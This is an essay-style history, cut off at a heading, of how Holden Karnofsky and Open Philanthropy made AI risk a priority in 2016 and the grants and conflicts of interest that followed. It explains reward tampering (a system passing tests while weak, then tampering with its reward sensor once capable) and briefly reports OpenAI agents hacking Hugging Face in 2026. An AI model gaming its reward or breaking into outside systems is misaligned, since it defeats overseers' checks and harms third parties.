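In March 2015, Open Philanthropy already ranked AI as a second-tier priority within global catastrophic risks, but thought the field had too little activity to keep a full-time specialist busy. By September, after working on the Future of Life Institute grant, GiveWell had raised AI's priority and thought interest was growing fast enough to justify a specialist. Dewey began work on a trial basis, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*.

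In May 2016, Karnofsky made AI "a major priority this year". He was mainly committing senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and planned for Open Philanthropy to spend more of it on AI in 2016 than on its other focus areas. He was not sure he would find any very large grants to make that year. He planned to review progress after about a year and reconsider how senior staff spent their time.

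The choice went against his usual preference for causes with plenty of "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could recommend without much investigation. He normally favoured such causes because Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff could spend. AI had few of these grants, and he expected the early work to be slow. He thought it could be a long time before he was recommending large sums.

### Importance

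Karnofsky expected AI to do much more good than harm, for example by speeding up science, improving medical diagnosis and making roads safer. He thought the dangers would come from transformative AI, not from the AI systems of 2016, and he described three kinds of risk.

One risk was misuse. AI might speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology, which authoritarians or terrorists could then acquire. He considered the potential damage "nearly limitless" and possibly permanent.

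He also worried about accidents, which could come from badly specified goals or from systems that fail to notice when their situation has changed. People may not catch the problem in time, because harmful behaviour can be mistaken for clever behaviour and may appear only in complicated real situations that tests miss. Organisations racing to release their systems would also have less time for precautions.

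Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take measures against it. He gave no figure and said he could imagine changing his view significantly within a year. The researchers he had spoken to disagreed widely about how large the risk was.

He also considered economic disruption, such as automation that left many people with worse jobs. Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on this because he expected the disruption to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

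Karnofsky compared AI with Open Philanthropy's work on US policy, which included criminal justice reform. He thought the stakes in AI were high enough to more than make up for the work having, say, only a 10% chance of being relevant within 20 years. That requires the stakes to be more than ten times as high, which is easy to believe of a change as large as the industrial revolution. He could think of no other development that was as likely to be as transformative in the same period and had such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes.

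### Neglectedness

Many people were working on AI, but few on its risks. Karnofsky found a handful of organisations focused on them. Most were connected to effective altruism, and few of their staff were experienced researchers in mainstream machine learning. He wanted leading researchers to take charge of the technical problems, but thought their field gave them little incentive. He also wanted institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments and companies should respond if transformative AI seemed close.

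Musk had been the main donor in 2015, but by May 2016 he was putting his time and money into OpenAI, then a new nonprofit research company. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale, and interested government funders seemed heavily constrained.

His standard for neglectedness was hard to apply, because a cause can also be too neglected to fund. Open Philanthropy had held back while the field was very small, became more interested as it grew, and then argued that it was still far smaller than it should be. These positions are compatible if a little activity makes a cause fundable long before it becomes crowded, which seems to have been true of AI safety in 2016.

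### Tractability

Karnofsky wrote that he had long seen the cause as important and neglected, and that tractability had been his biggest reservation. He had worried that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". He had put a lot of weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much by then that any early technical work would probably be irrelevant. He had made much the same argument to Tallinn in 2011.

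He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The argument was weaker in the case he cared about most, where transformative AI arrived within 20 years, because present methods would then be more likely to resemble those used to build it. After more conversations about open technical problems, he also believed there was substantial work worth doing however long the technology took.

The problems included learning what people value by observing their behaviour, stopping systems from causing far-reaching side effects, and making neural networks easier to understand. He explained only one problem for general readers, reward tampering, and illustrated it with DeepMind's Atari program.

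This is a research problem because a system that tampers with its reward sensor is doing what its designers told it to do, which is to get the highest reward. Better learning won't remove the problem and may cause it, since a weak system can't discover how to tamper with the sensor. A system could pass every test while it was weak, then start tampering once it had more ability and more access to the world. Researchers would need to design a system that pursued what the reward was supposed to measure, even though it could observe that only indirectly.

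Karnofsky thought researchers could start on this immediately, and that a solution might reduce accidents directly or lead to a better one. Even if neither happened, he expected concrete problems to attract people who might be needed later. On 24 June he added a link to a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper gave outsiders something specific to judge, though it was co-written by his advisers Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, who had helped to persuade him.

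He was less sure about work on misuse. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, and worried that people paid to discuss misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible. But he also thought exaggerated media coverage had already created a real risk of premature regulation, so it might be worth funding an institution that could give credible advice on whether regulation was wise, even if it only argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

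On tractability, he saw "a reasonable amount of potential" if more people and institutions took up the subject, and he thought this was enough given the cause's importance and neglectedness.

### How much depended on the next 20 years

The 20-year estimate supported the claims that AI was important and that work on it could be useful. Karnofsky said that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have considered AI important enough to be a focus area, but Open Philanthropy "would not be prioritizing it as highly".

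He chose 20 years because he thought philanthropy was slow. Many donors had waited a very long time for results, especially when helping a field grow. A danger that might arrive in 20 years was therefore urgent for a donor, even if it seemed remote to others.

By Karnofsky's own account, then, AI would not have been at the top of the list without a chance well above zero, though it could still have been on it. He did not say how low the chance would have to be, between 10% and "negligible", for AI to lose the top place. The statement also does not show that the estimate changed his mind, since he had found a similar figure reasonable in 2011 and still did not recommend the Institute. By 2016 he had investigated the estimate himself and had work to fund that he thought might help.

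### Hits-based giving

On 4 April 2016, a month before the announcement, Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's explanation of why it was willing to make bets like this. He called the approach "hits-based giving". The idea came from venture capital, where investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few enormous successes to cover the losses.

Karnofsky gave the example of two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, while the other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally promising. He was prepared to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough.

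Karnofsky thought the history of philanthropy favoured risky grants. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that these cases might suffer from survivorship bias, since donors whose risky projects failed are easier to forget.

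To avoid ruling out such successes, he gave up several rules that GiveWell's readers might have expected. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence or a high probability of success. It would not defer to expert opinion, although he would take it as a bad sign if no experts agreed with him. It would not expect to justify every decision convincingly in writing, or make avoiding friendships with grantees and advisers an overriding priority.

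Some of these rules resemble the standards he had applied to the Singularity Institute in 2012, when he counted its weak endorsements and lack of clear written answers against it. He still wanted staff to understand a cause deeply, look for the best counterarguments and consider how much harm a project could do if it was misguided. The Institute of 2012 would probably also have struggled to satisfy him on leadership.

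Hits-based giving clearly permits a bet on a 10% chance. But a safety grant has a lower chance of success, because the 10% AI forecast must come true, there must be a serious danger, and the grant must make the difference. If the last two conditions each had a one in ten chance, for illustration, the overall chance would be one in 1,000. Karnofsky set no lower limit on the odds he would accept, so hits-based giving alone gives no way to tell a good long shot from Pascal's mugging. He relied on his investigation of the probabilities to make that distinction.

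Another weakness of the comparison with venture capital is that AI safety grants are not independent bets. An investor who makes ten independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, has about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But if transformative AI is a century away, most AI safety grants may turn out to have been premature. Open Philanthropy spread its bets mainly by also working on other causes, such as farm animal welfare and biosecurity.

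### Twenty-five conversations with researchers

Before the announcement, Karnofsky's team spent about two months seeking out AI researchers they did not already know well, especially critics. They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time he published. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest with students or junior researchers.

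They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most people with an opinion seemed generally supportive of Open Philanthropy's aims, though Karnofsky was careful not to claim they endorsed everything he had written. A couple were highly sceptical. A few well-known researchers he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk.

Those refusals matter in such a small sample. If "a couple" means two, 8% of the researchers interviewed were highly sceptical. If all ten of the missing researchers were too, the share of the combined group would be 34%. The true figure is probably in between, because some of the ten may have been busy. The researchers interviewed also had a reason to be polite, because they were talking to a funder that had just become interested in their field.

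Most of the researchers Karnofsky spoke to had not spent much time thinking about the risks, so their support was weak evidence, just as experts' earlier silence had been. He seems to have recognised this, since he wrote that the conversations had made him only slightly more positive about the cause. The conversations were more useful for showing that mainstream researchers would not necessarily be hostile to his plans.

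### Karnofsky's reservations

He wrote that there was much room for debate about the decision, and ended the announcement with a list of what might be wrong with it:

- His estimate for transformative AI rested on limited information, some of which he could not share.
- Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber", where its closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced its views.
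- Its work might encourage inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature regulation.
- Well-funded AI laboratories might do all the necessary safety work themselves and make its grants superfluous.
- It might be futile to predict or plan for such distant and poorly understood risks.
- Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy to prevent, so that early work would look like a waste.

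The echo chamber is the most worrying of these because it would affect how Open Philanthropy judged the others. Open Philanthropy had learned about timelines, technical problems and other researchers' opinions largely through the same few advisers. Karnofsky's main remedy was to talk to more people outside the circle, and the 25 conversations were a start. But he had also just argued that a funder looking for hits should accept some risk of an echo chamber, because excluding friends could mean missing the best ideas.

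Dewey (2017) gave an update on all three criteria in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Short timelines still looked plausible, few other funders had appeared, and the work looked more tractable because researchers had been easier to interest than expected. Dewey ran the programme, so he was not a neutral judge of it, but he was frank about its weaker half, saying that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure" how to build a field of people who studied what governments and companies should do about AI.

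He also showed how the 20-year estimate had begun to shape individual grants. A major test for any project was whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. Dewey now gave the forecast as a fixed date, 2036, so that it would not move back a year every year.

### The Berkeley centre

On 29 August 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its launch at the University of California, Berkeley, with a five-year grant of $5,555,550. Its leader was Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had told GiveWell in 2014 that the risks needed attention. His collaborators included Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2008 panel on AI's long-term future.

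The grant followed directly from the new priority. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell several times, but they began to talk concretely about a new centre only after the decision (Open Philanthropy, 2016). Russell already had some money, including about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, but would not have announced a centre without substantial new funding. He estimated that the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

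Open Philanthropy knew of no senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks it cared about. It hoped that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and an easier subject to build a career in. It had found that successful attempts to create a field very often included new academic centres.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. This was an easy standard for reputation, but few funders publish forecasts that could embarrass them. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a larger renewal, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists as $11,955,246 over five years.

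*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI risk at around $7.5 million soon after the Berkeley grant. That grant made up most of the total, and the rest was mainly the earlier grant to the Future of Life Institute and the $500,000 for MIRI.

### The OpenAI grant

The next large grant was about four times that total. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

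OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. It based its case for the grant on the influence and knowledge it expected to gain from the partnership.

Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years. In that case, it thought, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important and would have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on safety. It also thought that because nobody could plan reliably ten years ahead, a close relationship with a leading developer might be more useful than any particular research project.

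In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. In his view, Open Philanthropy was vouching for OpenAI as a safety project by taking the seat. Open Philanthropy had said that OpenAI had significant other funding, which supports his premise about the money. It had also listed greater legitimacy for safety work among the benefits it wanted, so each side may have hoped to gain from the other's reputation.

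The grant also made the worry about an echo chamber more concrete. Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI by then and advised Open Philanthropy. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, which lets readers discount the decision, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether someone without those ties would have made the same one.

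Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important. It is much harder to tell whether the board seat made OpenAI safer, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the in-depth review it planned for the end of the three years. In July 2026, a group of AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy had helped to start.

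### From millions to a billion a year

Spending on AI grew greatly after those first grants. According to an older summary on Open Philanthropy's website, its AI programme had made more than 240 grants, worth over $370 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, has the most recent figures, which cover technical AI safety, security and building the field.

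| Year | Committed to this AI work |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion |

If the 2026 projection holds, commitments for 2024 through 2026 will total more than $1.5 billion. The commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone exceed the older total, so that total must cover a different set of grants or an earlier period, and the two totals cannot be added together.

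In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about 47 times what Open Philanthropy had given to the cause by September 2016. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Staff time is its main limit, as it was in 2016, so it has started making decisions faster. For example, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation.

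Alexander Berger, who ranked AI third among catastrophic risks in 2014, is now Coefficient Giving's chief executive. In his interview with Smith, he recalled the original reasoning as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" and said the early bets had "aged really well". His summary of the reasoning matches what Karnofsky wrote at the time, but as chief executive he has reason to praise his organisation's judgement.

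AI has not displaced the kind of giving GiveWell began with. Coefficient Giving also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a further $3.5 billion for the next two years, much of it for malaria.

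## Karnofsky's own explanation and its rivals

When Karnofsky announced the new priority in May 2016, he promised to explain later how his thinking had changed. Open Philanthropy published his explanation that September as *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) summarised it on the organisation's blog on 6 September.

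Karnofsky described three changes in his views. He now took AI risk seriously, and value alignment in particular. He had come to respect the effective altruism community, whose early members had introduced him to the subject. He had also stopped believing that a project needs feedback loops to do much good.

None of these is a change in how much Karnofsky valued future people. He had no obvious reason to hide such a change, since many of his readers cared about the far future and would have welcomed it. He also still rejected the claim that caring about future generations makes it irrational to donate to GiveWell's top charities, and stood by most of what he had said about this in January 2014. The document is therefore good evidence that he did not think his moral views had changed, but weaker evidence about what changed the others' minds.

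### Why he wanted feedback loops

In 2007 Karnofsky thought that any one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable, and that people found good ideas by repeatedly correcting their work in response to feedback. Those who had done this often would develop useful intuitions that they could not easily put into words. He also thought that knowledge was widely spread, so it was better to get comments from many people than to look for one person who understood everything. He believed society as a whole learned in a similar way, because people copied whatever visibly succeeded, for example by making a profit.

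He already believed a few projects did far more good than the rest, but he doubted anyone could identify them in advance by estimating how many lives they would save. He preferred to consider the people involved and how many chances they would have to discover something unexpected.

These views shaped GiveWell. Karnofsky thought nonprofits had very poor feedback loops, because the signals they responded to had little to do with whether they helped anyone. He hoped that GiveWell's openness and insistence on measurement would improve them. The same views explain why one of his complaints in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was "resistance to feedback loops". The Institute was theorising about a machine that did not exist, with little input from outside experts and no good way to find out whether it was wrong.

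If Karnofsky had still thought in 2016 that feedback loops were nearly essential, that belief alone would probably have blocked the new priority. Better arguments about AI would not have helped much, because he would still have distrusted acting on any argument that nobody could test.

### What he learned from history

Early on, GiveWell Labs studied the history of philanthropy. Its staff looked through 100 claimed successes and asked major foundations about their successes and disappointments. Karnofsky was surprised to find so many impressive cases. Many had involved little of the trial and error he expected and had turned out fairly close to the funder's original vision.

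He then read more widely about how human life had improved, mostly in his own time and without keeping good records. He came to believe that deliberate government policy had helped many countries industrialise. He was also struck by three research organisations: Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory where the transistor was invented; Xerox PARC, which developed much of the modern desktop computer; and DARPA, the US military agency that funded a forerunner of the internet. He thought all three had faced very little competition or accountability and had produced great value by making risky long-term investments.

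These laboratories are an imperfect comparison for AI safety. They were sheltered from the market, but their engineers still got plenty of technical feedback because they could test whether a transistor amplified a signal. A safety researcher in 2016 could test a method on a small AI system, but could not test whether it would control a system far more capable than any in existence.

Karnofsky was more surprised by the record of thinkers who relied on simple logic. His main example was Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who pioneered utilitarianism and reached moral conclusions that many people found repugnant. Karnofsky found that Bentham had called for equal rights for women, the right to divorce, and the abolition of slavery and the death penalty. Bentham had also wanted to decriminalise homosexual acts and was an early advocate for animals. Karnofsky would have expected Bentham's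 method to produce many views that look foolish today.

Karnofsky saw a similar pattern among other Enlightenment thinkers and among scientists who had reached correct views from very few facts. He thought even past futurists, though far from mostly right, had been accurate enough to suggest that long-term forecasting was not futile.

Karnofsky concluded that a simple argument with a startling conclusion and no clear flaw deserved serious attention, even if it made people uncomfortable. He had previously expected such arguments to prove wrong under investigation. He thought the case for worrying about AI was one of these arguments, as were the cases for some of Open Philanthropy's work on immigration and land use.

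Bentham is a convenient example for someone with Karnofsky's outlook, because calling Bentham's positions prescient requires agreeing with them, and people who share his broad approach to ethics are especially likely to agree. Bentham also spent years promoting the panopticon, a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching, which many later readers have found sinister. Most of the positions on Karnofsky's list are moral claims, so they provide little evidence of whether logic can predict what a new technology will do.

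His other evidence came from GiveWell's own work. Measuring what charities achieved had proved much harder than he expected, which by his old reasoning should have made him even more pessimistic about them. Yet on field visits he found fewer problems than he had expected, even at organisations that he had not come to inspect and that did not meet GiveWell's criteria. These observations were informal, but he had not chosen those organisations for being famous successes.

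### Were these only the survivors?

Most of Karnofsky's historical examples were famous successes, so they may suffer from survivorship bias. He had described this problem himself in 2012, when he warned that people judging a new project tend to compare it with organisations whose accomplishments they have heard of, which are unusually effective. He gave this as a reason to be wary of the Institute.

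Karnofsky gave two answers in 2016. The first was that the philanthropic successes came from a handful of the largest and best-known foundations, so he doubted they were just the lucky few among an enormous number of funders. He made the same point in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's post on hits-based giving. The second was that many scientists had made several important contributions, sometimes in unrelated fields. For example, the philosopher Immanuel Kant did notable work in astronomy, and the chemist Svante Arrhenius did early work on the greenhouse effect. Karnofsky also looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own subjects. He found some, such as Linus Pauling, who campaigned for vitamin C as a medical treatment, but fewer than he expected.

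The answer about foundations is incomplete. It makes luck among funders less likely, but a large foundation makes many grants, and people remember the one that led to the Green Revolution. The answer about scientists is better. If 10,000 scientists each proposed two bold ideas, and each idea had a 1% chance of being right by luck, about 200 scientists would be right at least once, but only about one would be right twice. A long list of people with several successes would therefore suggest skill. Even so, a famous scientist's second idea gets more attention than an unknown scientist's, and skill in chemistry may not carry over to predicting AI.

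The larger difficulty is that a list of successes can't give a success rate. Suppose history books record 20 successes from projects with good feedback loops and 10 from speculative projects. If people tried 100 projects of each kind, the success rates were 20% and 10%. If they tried 10,000 speculative projects, the success rate for those was 0.1%, but the history books would look the same.

Karnofsky had started from the position, which he called "fairly extreme", that feedback loops were necessary for doing good. A few clear exceptions are enough to refute that, however many failures went unrecorded. He claimed little more than that such exceptions existed. He still attributed an overwhelming number of contributions to feedback loops, competition and selection, and thought that people with little time to investigate could reasonably keep his old rule. His reading justified dropping the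 rule, which would have excluded AI safety, but it gave him no particular reason to expect AI safety work to succeed.

The timing also suggests that the history of philanthropy was not decisive by itself. GiveWell Labs opened in September 2011 and began studying that history early on, yet in May 2012 Karnofsky was still criticising the Institute for its lack of feedback loops. Either the lesson took years to influence him, or what he read and saw later mattered more.

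### The community he had distrusted

Karnofsky liked people such as Vassar and Shulman when he met them in 2007. He enjoyed their blogs and their habit of explaining why they believed things, with little concern for politeness. He spent some of his free time with the group in New York and attended the Singularity Summit in 2011. But he doubted that he should give their ideas much weight. They had few impressive achievements, and in his experience they were often hard to work with and failed at fairly modest goals.

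Some of the people worried about AI risk thought Karnofsky was rejecting their ideas just because the ideas sounded absurd. He accepted that this might have been a factor, "even a major one", though he had tried hard to guard against it.

Karnofsky also worried about the opposite bias. He suspected that both he and they overrated arguments made in a style they liked. He therefore tried to become more like people who had succeeded at things, and less like people who seemed to "speak my language" but accomplished little.

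By 2016 he had given up this precaution. He had expected to move towards the views of conventionally successful people as he learned more, but he moved towards those of effective altruists. He decided that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about these subjects, or had habits of thought better suited to their own work.

The community had changed too. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, both became full-time organisations in 2012, and the term "effective altruism" became prominent in 2013. Karnofsky came to see the movement as the closest thing GiveWell had to a peer group. Shulman especially impressed him, because he thought Shulman read research as critically as GiveWell did. He had also learned that staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford generally expected they could argue that the important scenarios had a chance of at least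 1%, or at least 10%.

Older texts mostly fit this account, but they suggest that Karnofsky was never as far from the group as it implies. He recalled in 2016 that altruism had not clearly seemed central to the group when he first met it. Yet on GiveWell's blog in June 2010, he praised a set of people including Vassar for thinking analytically about how to do as much good as possible, and wrote that "their values overlap strongly with ours". By January 2014, he was also discussing existential risk at the community's own events. In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Yudkowsky remarks that he knew Karnofsky's opinions mostly from the Effective Altruism Summit.

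Karnofsky's reasoning may also have been circular. He respected the community more because it had recognised AI risk early, and he trusted arguments about AI risk more because he respected the community. Suppose new evidence should double the odds that AI is dangerous. If it also improves his opinion of the people who warned of it, and he doubles the odds again out of respect for them, he has counted the evidence twice and quadrupled the odds.

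He had other reasons to respect the community's judgement. Open Philanthropy's criteria had also led it to farm animal welfare and biosecurity, two causes that effective altruists already favoured. But many of the staff who applied those criteria were effective altruists, so the agreement may partly reflect beliefs they already shared with the community.

### Friends, housemates and advisers

A rival explanation is that Karnofsky changed his mind in large part because he trusted the people advising him. He was not an AI researcher, so he relied on advisers to tell him which technical arguments were good. Those advisers were his friends, and many people in their circles took AI risk seriously. Even if everyone was honest, he might have found an argument more convincing because a friend made it, and heard the best objections less often.

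Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether his social circle had influenced him. He wrote that changes in it had been a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Beckstead, through whom he had heard more of the community's views. He said his other housemates tended to be like him, sympathetic to effective altruists' goals but not closely involved with them. He reported otherwise having "little social interaction" with the community, though a fair amount of professional contact.

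This is hard to reconcile with what he had written a few months earlier. In Open Philanthropy's April 2016 post, he described himself as part of the effective altruism community, with "many social ties" in it, and said his interest in effective altruism had led him to live with people who shared it. In May, he called Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt "close friends" whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism.

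The difference most likely comes from how Karnofsky defined "effective altruism community". In September, he used the term to mean people he had not first met as GiveWell's donors or promoters. Friends he had made through GiveWell might fall outside that group, even if they shared its concern about AI. His "relatively minor" may therefore be accurate under this narrow definition. The September document does not mention Amodei, Olah or Steinhardt, although their estimates were central to his forecast for transformative AI.

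Still, Karnofsky already knew several of these people when he rejected the Institute, so his later change of mind can't be explained simply by his making new friends and adopting their opinions. Beckstead was arguing with him about existential risk in 2010. Amodei joined the call with Tallinn in 2011, and both men commented on the draft of the 2012 critique. According to GiveWell, Amodei and Steinhardt went with Karnofsky to meet MIRI in 2013. Moskovitz later thanked "Daniela", evidently Amodei's sister, for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco around 2010 for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna.

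Amodei had doubts of his own in 2011, when he questioned whether anyone knew enough about the danger to start reducing it, but by 2016 he was writing papers on how to prevent accidents with AI. Even if Karnofsky followed his friends, that doesn't explain why Amodei changed his mind. Progress in deep learning could have persuaded both men separately, or they could have persuaded each other.

A more careful version of the social explanation depends on how close the contact became. By 2016 Karnofsky was working and living with Beckstead. An argument may have much more effect on someone who hears it every week at home and at work than on someone who hears it occasionally from an acquaintance.

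### The OpenAI grant and conflicts of interest

By March 2017 the ties were closer still. The OpenAI grant page disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with Dario Amodei and Christiano. He had not named his other housemates in 2016, so the two men may have moved in later.

On the same page, Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations best suited to a close partnership. It based this "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. The advisers' judgement was sound, since both laboratories went on to lead the field, but they were not neutral. Open Philanthropy also listed its existing informal relationships with OpenAI's staff as an advantage, because they would make communication easier.

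Karnofsky had presented connections as an advantage before. In the May 2016 announcement, which he wrote while Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell, he argued that careless funding could easily do harm, and that the best protection was to know the people who had thought most about the problem. This argument is reasonable, especially in a field with few recognised experts, but it also means the people best placed to improve a decision were those most likely to have a stake in it.

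To reduce the risk of bias, Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would always disclose relevant connections to its decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and get advice from staff with no personal ties to the people involved. Key staff would try to understand the most important issues themselves and ask how their relationships might be distorting their view. But he refused to bar friends from being advisers or applicants.

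Outsiders cannot see most of these safeguards. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funded. Readers could then no longer take those relationships into account, although Open Philanthropy's decision-makers still could.

### Critics of the network

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's scholarly account of how this network grew, names Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano as the three people who represented a new outlook from about 2015. They expected more gradual progress in AI than MIRI did, thought the technical problems were easier to solve, and wanted to work closely with AI companies. Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team at some point, and Karnofsky ran the field's main funder.

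The chapter cites a complaint by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". It explains that this could be dangerous because nobody can learn from repeated human extinctions, and if no catastrophe happens, it is very hard to show which grant helped to prevent it. Funders must therefore judge their grants by indirect signs, which they choose according to what they already believe about AI.

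Together, these points make a serious case against the network. When results can't reveal a funder's mistakes, it has to rely on critics to correct them. But a dominant funder also decides who can afford to work in the field. If it favours people who share its assumptions, it will later find that most of the experts agree with it. In 2012 Karnofsky raised a very similar concern about the Institute, which he feared was too inclined to listen to and hire people who shared its preconceptions.

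The best reply to the charge that everyone in the field thinks alike is that they disagree about a great deal. Campos and Schiff themselves describe bitter arguments over whether OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger or increase it, and over whether to pause AI development. Open Philanthropy's grantees include people on different sides. This only partly rebuts the charge, because most people in the field still agree that AI could cause an extreme catastrophe, and someone who doubted that would have less reason to apply for a grant.

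The OpenAI grant shows how hard such disputes are to settle. Critics say the money helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so made the world more dangerous. Defenders, including Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, so the grant gave Open Philanthropy influence over safety while barely speeding up AI progress. This is plausible for the money, but it does not answer Hoffman's point about Open Philanthropy's endorsement, which other investors could not easily have replaced.

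### From grantmaker to Anthropic employee

After the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who became president of Anthropic. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) gave the marriage as one reason for leaving Open Philanthropy. He was no longer closely involved in making grants, and thought the organisation would benefit if this were clearer to everyone. He remained on its board for the time being and became a visiting scholar at Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank.

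In the comments, a reader pointed out that Karnofsky might be among the people with the most to lose financially if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights, and that selling them would make little difference, since he "could still not claim impartiality" while married to the company's president. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he believed that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect.

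Nine months later he joined Anthropic himself. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he thinks a leading AI company can reduce the danger by developing cheap safety measures that rivals might copy, trying out policies that regulators might later impose, and gathering evidence about what advanced AI can do.

None of this could have given him a financial motive in 2016, because Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI was a nonprofit. His later career is better evidence of how durable the ties were. It also means that when he now looks back on the 2016 decision, he is judging a choice that helped build the field in which he and his family work.

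### What would separate the explanations?

Karnofsky's account can establish which reasons he was aware of, and older texts can confirm when he first gave them, but neither can show how much each reason influenced him. He wrote that he had changed his mind gradually, seemingly because of new observations rather than because he had discovered a logical mistake or a hidden motive. But he often got those observations from friends, and even an honest person may be unable to tell how much of an argument's appeal comes from the person making it.

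It is hard to tell from the timing whether evidence about AI or friendship was the main cause of Karnofsky's change of mind, because new evidence arrived and the people around him changed in the same period, between 2013 and 2015. In those years he moved to San Francisco and hired Beckstead, Bostrom published his book, and researchers met in Puerto Rico. Private forecasts from before and after each of these events would help, but Karnofsky has not published any.

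The cases where Karnofsky disagreed with his friends are more useful evidence of their influence. He lived and worked with Beckstead without accepting Beckstead's view of the far future. Christiano was the adviser most optimistic about MIRI, yet Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much smaller grant than it could have used. These cases show that Karnofsky did not simply adopt his friends' conclusions, but his friends could still have influenced which questions he thought worth asking, or how long he investigated a strange idea before giving up on it.

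The best test would have been to show the same technical evidence to researchers outside the network. Karnofsky described something similar in May 2016. Ideally, he wrote, leading researchers from many parts of the field would discuss the open problems at length and then perhaps use a Delphi method, in which experts forecast separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. If their figure had been close to his friends' 10%, friendship would have looked much less important as an explanation. He thought the exercise might take years to arrange, if busy researchers would agree to it at all, and he made AI a priority without it.

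## Whether the priority depended on valuing the far future

Karnofsky's concern for future people changed little before 2016, so it can't explain why AI moved up Open Philanthropy's list. Still, Open Philanthropy might not have prioritised AI without it.

Whether GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would have prioritised AI risk with less concern for future people depends on how much less. Someone who counts only living people values preventing extinction as much as saving everyone alive today. Karnofsky suggested valuing it about five times as much, and Bostrom's astronomical waste argument implies a vastly larger multiple. So prioritising AI risk might have required some concern for future people, but not Bostrom's argument.

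### What counted as a catastrophe

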